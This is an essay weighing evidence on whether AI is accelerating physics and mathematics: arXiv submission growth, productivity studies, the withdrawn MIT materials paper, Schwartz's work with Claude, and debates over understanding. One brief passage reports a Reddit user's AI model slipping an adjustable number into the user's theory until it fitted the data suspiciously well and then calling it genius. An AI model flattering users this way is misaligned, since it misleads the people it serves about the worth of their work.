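People who have looked at the new papers disagree about their quality. Woit skimmed the high-energy theory papers from August and saw no sign of better or more interesting work, "rather the opposite". Huxiu reports that Matthew Schwartz thinks many of the papers are badly written but the science is probably solid. The astronomer behind telescoper, who edits the *Open Journal of Astrophysics*, says that plausible-looking but flawed papers make up much of the increase there. All three are giving impressions, and none can have read more than a fraction of the papers.

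*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) looked for more systematic evidence in about 70,000 arXiv papers from several fields. The numbers of figures, tables and theorems per paper had not risen since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. People who had been posting since before 2020 were named on more papers, but mainly because teams had grown. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per person was flat.

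Brand also had GPT-5.4 look for errors in 4,800 proofs, to find out whether authors had already run this kind of check. An AI referee makes mistakes of its own, but they matter less for this purpose. If authors had run such checks, the model should have found fewer errors in recent proofs. If anything, it found more in 2025 than in earlier years, including algebra slips that a language model could easily have caught. Most of the surge in high-energy theory came after the period Brand studied, so repeating the study next year could give quite different results.

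ArXiv's staff and volunteer moderators also have to check the extra papers. September's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets for them, more than one for every five papers. By July arXiv was rejecting a growing share of papers, and the number it held for closer review was growing even faster, CERN Courier reported. ArXiv now suspends authors for a year if their papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist.

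Since 1 October arXiv has also limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on moderators' time rather than on how much science people do. The cap may be a reasonable response to the rise in submissions, but it makes the figures harder to interpret. If growth levels off in 2027, it could be because AI is no longer increasing the number of papers written or because the cap is keeping papers off arXiv.

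Good papers may go unread if there are too many of them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, compares the situation to an endless buffet, where nobody could digest all the food even if every dish were superb. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that he expects many papers that are correct but that nobody cares about. A correct paper that nobody reads adds nothing to what physicists know, though an AI system might later find and use it.

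### Scientists who use AI publish more

The largest study of AI's effect on scientists, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, including physics. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to tell from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. It identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75%, and mostly agreed with human experts on a sample. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI led a project 1.37 years earlier than those who did not.

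For most of the period, AI meant older machine learning, such as programs that classify images, so the figures are weak evidence about today's agents. A bigger problem is that scientists choose whether to use AI. Those with more money, data or ambition may adopt new tools sooner and would publish more anyway. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, still found an advantage for those who used AI, and concluded that AI itself contributes. The comparison helps, but two scientists with similar early careers can be in very different positions by the time one of them adopts AI.

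The method may also be more likely to count prolific scientists as AI users, because it detects AI in papers and each extra paper is another chance to be counted. Suppose AI has no effect. Half of all scientists write one paper a year, half write five, and every paper has the same small chance of involving AI. Five-sixths of the apparent AI users will come from the prolific half. These apparent users will average 4.3 papers a year, while everyone else averages about three. That gap is much smaller than the one in the study, but real scientists' output is more unequal than in this example.

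Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing each paper in an abstract space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and calculating how much of the space a batch of papers covers. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Fewer than one in a hundred papers were AI papers, so this does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by 4.63%.

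Earlier AI work was most concentrated in areas with a lot of data. Output has jumped in high-energy theory, even though that pattern suggested it would be among the last fields to change because it gets few new measurements. Language models seem to affect different fields from earlier AI because they can work on equations without a large dataset from the field. The finding about narrower topics may therefore not apply to language models, although they could narrow research in other ways.

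### Comparisons with a control group

AlphaFold allows a fairer test because its predictions arrived for hundreds of thousands of proteins at once, and biologists did not choose which proteins were included. The predictions are much less useful for proteins whose structures biologists had already determined, so those proteins can serve as a control group. Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins with no earlier structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to that group. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in funding, cannot explain the difference. They have so far found no sign that early-stage drug development is turning to these proteins.

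Even this design doesn't show that biology sped up. Suppose there were 100 studies of each group of proteins, and biologists shifted ten studies from the familiar group to the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar group would then have 110 studies and the familiar group 90, a 22% increase in the first relative to the second, with no increase in the total. Hill and Stein describe their result as a shift in the direction of research. More attention to little-studied proteins may well be valuable, but it is a different benefit from more research.

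Giving physicists free access to AI models by lottery would provide better evidence. AI companies already give some physicists free access. According to Huxiu, Anthropic asked Schwartz what he would do with more computing, and gave it to him after he answered that he would have to try it and see. If a company instead chose randomly among applicants, researchers could compare winners and losers a few years later, and differences in talent or ambition would mostly cancel out. They would have to compare the two groups' discoveries, because comparing the number of papers would show only that free access produces more of them.

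### The materials study that MIT disowned

For about six months, economists appeared to have a study of this kind. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had given its researchers, in random order, an AI tool for finding new materials. The researchers with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. News outlets covered the results widely.

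In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science questioned parts of the work, according to *Radiologists use AI to automate tasks, not jobs*, a news digest. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists who had championed the paper, took the concerns to the university. In May, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn because the author had not done so. MIT says student privacy laws prevent it from disclosing the outcome of its review, so the public still doesn't know what went wrong.

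Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking out because the paper was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science, though no journal had published it. Outsiders could not check the data because the paper did not name the company. The results also looked plausible, since the gains shrank at each step from material to patent to product, as one would expect if the later steps were bottlenecks. That may have made readers less suspicious. Any forecast that used the paper's numbers needs other support, but discrediting the paper does not show that AI fails to help materials scientists.

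### Seven questions about a claim

Most claims that AI is speeding up science come from announcements about a single result. These questions cover the main ways such a claim can be mistaken.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What counts as the output? | A draft, a proof and a confirmed prediction are very different amounts of progress |
| Who chose the problem? | People may have picked one that suits AI |
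| How many attempts failed? | A method that works once in two hundred tries can look as good as one that works every other time |
| How did people check the result? | Referees miss errors, and different models can make the same one |
| What did it cost? | The bill includes experts' time as well as computing |
| What would people have done without AI? | The size of the speedup depends on the comparison |
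| Did the slowest step get faster? | If not, the answer may arrive no sooner |

Schwartz's paper on particle collisions is a good test case because he described in such detail how he and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote it. In *Vibe physics*, he says they produced a rigorous, impactful paper in two weeks instead of the usual year.

The output is much more than a draft because it includes testable predictions, but nobody has yet reported confirming them. Schwartz chose a problem that suits AI, so the paper is evidence only about problems of that kind.

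He is unusually open about failures, including the models' attempts to write the whole paper from a single prompt. But this is one project, and he says most of the more ambitious problems he tried with AI did not work out.

Schwartz, an expert on the subject, checked every step. Another case suggests that his check is stronger evidence than a journal's approval. In late 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu announced a published paper in theoretical physics whose main idea had come from GPT-5, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped publicise it. *We are in the era of Science Slop* (superposer, 2025), by a colleague of Hsu's, argues that physicists had known the answer to the paper's question for 35 years, and that the paper gets it wrong. The next useful check of Schwartz's result would be for another group to derive it independently.

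Claude used 36 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for, and just over 40 hours on an ordinary processor. At Anthropic's list prices for Opus 4.5, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the tokens would have cost between $180 and $900. Schwartz's time was worth a good deal more. A physicist without his experience might have supervised Claude less closely and published the wrong formula.

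The size of the speedup depends most on the comparison. Two weeks instead of a year is a 26-fold speedup, but a year is roughly how long the project would take with a graduate student. Compared with Schwartz working alone, the speedup is only six- to elevenfold. He might never have done the project without AI, since he would normally give such a project to a student. In that case physics gained an extra paper, but a student may have missed the chance to learn from writing it.

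The calculation may have been the slowest step in this project, because experiments recorded electron–positron collisions of this kind decades ago and physicists can compare the prediction with existing data. That is unusual in particle physics. In software development, the slowest step lies elsewhere. Brand cites research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased the amount of code people wrote more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on how much software they released. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, repeats a comparison with widening a road when a tollbooth is causing the queue.

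Schwartz's paper is good evidence that an expert working with Claude can finish a suitable calculation several times faster than alone, although the exact speedup depends on Schwartz's guess about how long he would have taken without Claude. The paper does not show how many of a physicist's projects are suitable.

### What would show that physics is speeding up

The most direct measure is the time from question to confirmed answer. Physicists could list open questions, then record when someone answers each one and when a second group confirms the answer. Making the list in advance would stop people from choosing only the questions that AI turned out to be good at.

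The list must also include the questions that nobody has answered yet. If half of the questions take one year and half take ten, then after two years every answered question will have taken one year. Anyone who timed only those would get an average of one year instead of the true five and a half, and would think physics was moving much faster than it is. Most AI results in physics are less than a year old, so the slow projects that people began with AI in 2026 are still missing from the record.

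Secrecy could make any speedup from AI harder to measure. According to Huxiu, Andreas Karch says physicists who think they have a big idea now need to keep much quieter about it, because anyone they tell can immediately set AI agents to work on it. If people reveal their questions only when they publish the answers, nobody else can tell how long the work took. Secrecy could also slow physics down, because colleagues often know why an idea won't work.

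Another measure is the share of new results that an independent group has reproduced. AI should make reproducing results easier in theoretical physics, because repeating a calculation now takes so little work. But the second calculation has to be independent, and different companies' models can make the same mistake, as they did in Schwartz's project. Agreement with a different method or with data is therefore better evidence than agreement with a second model.

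Physicists could also measure whether other groups use a result. Citations are a poor guide to this, because people cite many papers they don't rely on, and AI makes it easy to add more. It would be better to count the experiments that use a new formula in their analysis, or the later calculations that depend on the result being right. It will be a few years before anyone can judge the papers of 2026 this way.

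An improvement could show up sooner where a calculation is the bottleneck. The anomaly in B-meson decays, for example, is unresolved largely because theorists can't calculate the effect of charm quarks accurately enough. If AI helped them do so, and separate groups using different methods got the same answer, physicists could interpret their existing measurements with much more confidence, and perhaps find out whether a new particle is involved. Solving that problem would be better evidence that AI is speeding science up than another 30% rise in the number of papers.

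For questions that need a new instrument, the relevant measure of speed is the time from proposal to first data. LIGO took 21 years just to get from the start of construction to its first detection. If AI is speeding up this part of physics, later projects of similar size should take less time, and their builders should be able to identify which stages got shorter.

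## Is a discovery that no person understands a substitute for science?

A discovery that nobody understands can be enough when people want to predict or build something and can check that it works. It is worth much less in fundamental physics, where people want to know why nature behaves as it does and often cannot test the answer. Even if science needs people to understand its results, people may not have to produce them. A more practical worry is that physicists may no longer learn to judge results, because they learn this by doing the calculations that AI now does for them.

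### The argument from understanding

Some philosophers and mathematicians doubt that solving problems, however many, would amount to replacing scientists. Their argument has three premises:

- Science aims at understanding as well as correct answers.
- Understanding belongs to people, or to communities of people.
- A machine that only delivers answers gives nobody understanding.

If all of these are true, such a machine leaves the main aim of science unmet and has not replaced scientists.

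Buccella (2026), a philosopher at the University at Albany, wrote *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?* Buccella's main argument is that scientists create knowledge as a community, through skilled practice, debate and shared standards, so automating the whole process would produce a caricature of science. Buccella adds that AI depends on what people already know. AlphaFold, for example, learned from protein structures that biologists had determined, and in Buccella's view it only makes existing information easier to analyse.

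The point about dependence is weak, because human scientists also learn from their predecessors, and a correct prediction of a shape that nobody had measured is new information. Requiring debate and cross-checking doesn't clearly exclude machines either. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had finished a calculation about black holes that physicists had set out in 2003 but found too laborious to complete. Huxiu reports that copies of Claude formed a research group, repeated each step independently and compared their results. Buccella's case therefore depends on the further claim that science gets its authority from human goals and experiences.

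*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because people could rarely find one without it. Other mathematicians then simplified the ideas, ideally until students could learn them from a textbook. If AI companies announce solutions faster than mathematicians can simplify the ideas in them, the number of solved problems will grow faster than understanding. The medallists mainly object to how companies use AI, and they think it could also help people understand mathematics.

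### Whether scientists want understanding or answers

Antoine Tilloy, a theoretical physicist, thinks the Fields medallists are being sore losers. He argues in *The short age of dragon riders* (Tilloy, 2026) that many of them became famous for solving problems, so it is self-serving to say now that the solutions were never really the goal. That is partly unfair, because mathematicians held this view long before AI threatened them. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) cites William Thurston, another Fields medallist, who wrote in 1994 that he preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding instead of how they prove theorems.

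But universities have not acted as if understanding came first. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the researcher Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about the purpose of mathematics but points out that departments count papers and journals compete for results. Doğan writes that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

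In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of attitudes among mathematicians, from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not want to tell either group that its attitude was wrong.

Understanding is more plausibly the aim of physics, whose purpose, according to *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026), is to explain the natural world. Yet physicists have used quantum mechanics for a century without agreeing on what it means. Many learned to "shut up and calculate" because the equations worked.

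In medicine, a treatment that works is often enough. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane worked it out in 1971. Doctors were right to prescribe it in the meantime. Particle physicists have made a similar trade-off in data analysis. In the talk *10,000 Einsteins*, Schwartz (2024) noted that machine learning identifies particles at colliders better than traditional methods do but gives less physical insight.

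Still, an explanation has practical value that a list of correct predictions lacks. Vane's work also showed why aspirin irritates the stomach, and chemists used it to design related drugs. Someone who knows why a rule works is more likely to foresee when it will fail. Engineers can do without that knowledge as long as they stay within tested conditions.

### What it takes to understand a theory

According to the philosopher Henk de Regt, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its typical consequences without calculating them exactly. For example, a physicist can see that heating a sealed container of gas will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

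A discovery can meet this standard without any one person following every step. The revised prediction for the muon's magnetism relies on supercomputer simulations of the strong force, and no person could work through the arithmetic. But physicists chose the equations, know why the method should work and can compare the results of separate groups. In pure mathematics, the proof that classifies all finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, runs to thousands of pages. In Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that no individual can fully absorb it. Mathematicians understand it collectively, each relying on parts that others have checked.

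Buccella cites the philosopher Emily Sullivan on the need to connect a model to established knowledge, but Sullivan is more favourable to AI than Buccella is. She argues that weak evidence for this connection limits understanding more than ignorance of the model's inner workings does. For example, an opaque program that recognises skin cancer can teach doctors something, because they have independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to disease.

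Whether a machine could itself understand a theory depends on the standard for understanding. In 2022 Mario Krenn, who designs physics experiments by computer, and his co-authors adapted de Regt's test for AI. The system would have to recognise a theory's consequences without exact calculation, apply them in a new context, and pass its understanding on to a human expert. They suggested a test in which a person or a machine teaches the theory to a human student, and a referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee could not tell whose explanations were better, the teacher would count as understanding the theory.

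Current systems would probably pass Krenn's test on some subjects and fail it on others. GPT-6 Astra found subtle errors in experts' solutions, which is hard to do by imitation alone. But Claude Opus 4.5 copied a formula from one physical system to another where it did not apply, and weaker agents used formulas for the wrong number of dimensions. Both mistakes show a failure to see what a formula depends on. Some philosophers would say that understanding also requires conscious experience, which the test cannot detect. Consciousness matters much more for appreciating a theory than for doing a physicist's job.

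### Machines that explain their answers

The argument from understanding applies only to a machine that gives answers without explaining them, and today's models also explain. Parisi and Zamponi could follow Claude's proof about jammed packings, whose central step takes one line, and learned from it how two theories are related. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Physics Professors Are Using AI Models as Physics Tutors* compares physicists who learn from AI with chess grandmasters, who have learned things from computers that no human player knew. According to Tilloy, Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 medallists, similarly plans to learn from AI proofs and pass them on.

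Long results are harder to understand. OpenAI's written proof that Yang–Mills theory exists takes up 1,147 pages. Huxiu reports that the committee that examined the machine-checked version used AI to digest the code and acknowledged that it did not fully understand the proof. Another team, which had used Claude on the same problem, said that such a manuscript could only be read with AI. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which mathematicians issued in June 2026, values proofs for both the certainty and the understanding they provide. The Yang–Mills proof has so far given physicists much more certainty than understanding.

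A fluent explanation can also mislead a reader who depends on AI to explain an AI's proof. One test of whether the reader understands the proof is whether they can use its idea on a new problem without help. Some results may have no short explanation. Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude* suggests that biology and materials science may contain stable, useful patterns that are too complicated for a person to hold in mind. AI could use these patterns but probably could not explain them to us.

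Schwartz argued in 2022 that passing understanding between people and AI would become a fundamental challenge. According to Huxiu, he now expects that AI will write whole papers by itself by the summer of 2027, and that a year later people will no longer understand what it is doing. If he is right, AI might in effect give people only answers, even if it also provided explanations.

### A theory of quantum gravity that nobody can follow

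Suppose an AI system writes a theory of quantum gravity that fits all known data, makes no new prediction that anyone can test, and is too long for any group of physicists to follow. Fitting the data would be weak evidence for it. General relativity and the Standard Model already fit almost everything physicists have measured, so any theory that reproduces both in the right conditions will also fit those measurements, and several incompatible theories could do this.

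If the theory were testable, physicists could use it as they use an opaque program, and trust it more each time a prediction came true. If it were short but untestable, they could at least look for contradictions, compare it with string theory and perhaps think of a test that its author had missed. If it were neither testable nor short, they could not tell whether it was true, and would learn nothing about space and time even if it was. Understanding therefore matters most where experiments are missing, because expert criticism is then the main check left. A computer could verify that the theory was consistent, but Daniel Harlow of MIT points out that there can be no machine-checked certificate that this is the theory of quantum gravity.

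A milder case arose on 25 November 2026, when Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI, posted a paper proposing a quantum theory of gravity. He had developed several of its calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over months, using about 400 million tokens. At 83 pages, the paper was short enough for experts to read, and they found gaps within days. *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim, 2026) calls it the work of a serious physicist that does not come close to its goal. The approach starts from Einstein's theory and turns its variables into quantum ones, but the result may not behave like Einstein's theory on large scales. Oppenheim found that the paper sidesteps a few of the problems that stalled this approach in the 1980s and assumes away or omits the others.

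Even here, some of the scrutiny came from AI. In atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a physicist who had only skimmed the paper describes discussing it with Claude, on the grounds that nobody has time to read papers any more. The conclusion, like Oppenheim's, is that important issues remain. But AI can also encourage bad theories. Huxiu mentions a Reddit user whose model kept slipping an adjustable number into the user's theory until it fitted the data suspiciously well, then called the theory genius.

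### Whether physicists would take the answer

In interviews for Kagan-Kans, which Huxiu retells, physicists were asked whether they would accept the end of physics as a human activity in exchange for the answer to quantum gravity.

Schwartz joked that this meant selling one's soul to the devil, then said he would do it and that people would have to be humbler. Juan Maldacena thinks it does not matter who creates the knowledge, as long as people can understand it. Harlow says he would refuse. He would find a bar where he could play the piano, and probably would not even look at the result.

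Harlow says that losing routine calculation does not sadden him. In his field, he says, most of the work is deciding what to do, and he may be 95% finished by the time he can start calculating. He seems to value taking part in the search, which even a perfect explanation of the finished theory would not replace. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist, has a similar concern about mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he warns that mathematicians could lose their direct experience of understanding.

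Maldacena's answer exposes a gap in the argument from understanding, because people can understand physics without doing research. Millions of people have learned relativity, and hardly any helped discover it. If AI made every discovery and taught it well, people could still understand physics. The argument shows that science needs people who understand it, but not that they have to be the ones doing the research. Someone who thinks research should stay human needs Harlow's reason or a practical one, such as needing people who can catch AI's mistakes.

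### How physicists learn to judge

Young physicists have made their names and developed intuition by doing calculations. Andreas Karch says that after students work through enough mechanical problems, the concept behind them suddenly makes sense, and he does not see how students could skip that stage.

Gowers gives an example from childhood. At about 11, trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, he wrote down the differences between successive cubes, and then the differences between those:

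| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 |
| Differences | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 | |
| Differences again | 12 | 18 | 24 | | |
| And again | 6 | 6 | | | |

He noticed that *n*th powers always end in a constant row equal to *n*! (here 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This did not prove the theorem, but it helped him understand the subject much better when a teacher later covered it. A student who asks an AI system gets the answer without this exploration. A doctoral student at Brown University told the Korean news site iNews24 (2026) that beginners also see only one solution when a problem may have several.

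Tilloy estimates that AI can now do most of what theoretical physicists used to do day to day during their doctorates, and thinks spending too long on such work will soon look unprofessional. People have given up lower-level skills before, such as extracting square roots by hand, and moved on to harder problems. That precedent is encouraging, but a calculator almost never gets a square root wrong, whereas Claude's draft contained a wrong formula. Schwartz found it only because he had long experience with such formulas, and the other models he used as checkers had their own blind spots.

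Suvrat Raju, one of the organisers of TheoPhysEval, has stopped taking doctoral students until he can see what they would face. Some students now earn $80 to $100 an hour writing questions for training AI, which Karch calls good extra money but not a career. Raju also sees an opportunity, because AI may free physicists from "shut up and calculate" and give them time to think. He expects that division of labour to last at least a few months and does not know what will follow.

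Any shortage of experts would appear slowly. Suppose a field has 1,000 people who can check a difficult paper, their careers last 30 years, and their ages are spread evenly. If the field trained nobody for ten years, about 667 would remain. If it also published 30% more papers, each remaining expert would have nearly twice as many to check. AI could do much of that checking, but people would still have to decide when to trust it.

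Departments could keep some calculations as exercises, or teach students to find errors in AI-written papers. Nobody yet knows whether either would build the same judgment. Departments could test this by training some students mainly through calculation and others mainly through supervising AI, then giving both groups Claude's early draft of Schwartz's paper and comparing how many in each group find the wrong formula.
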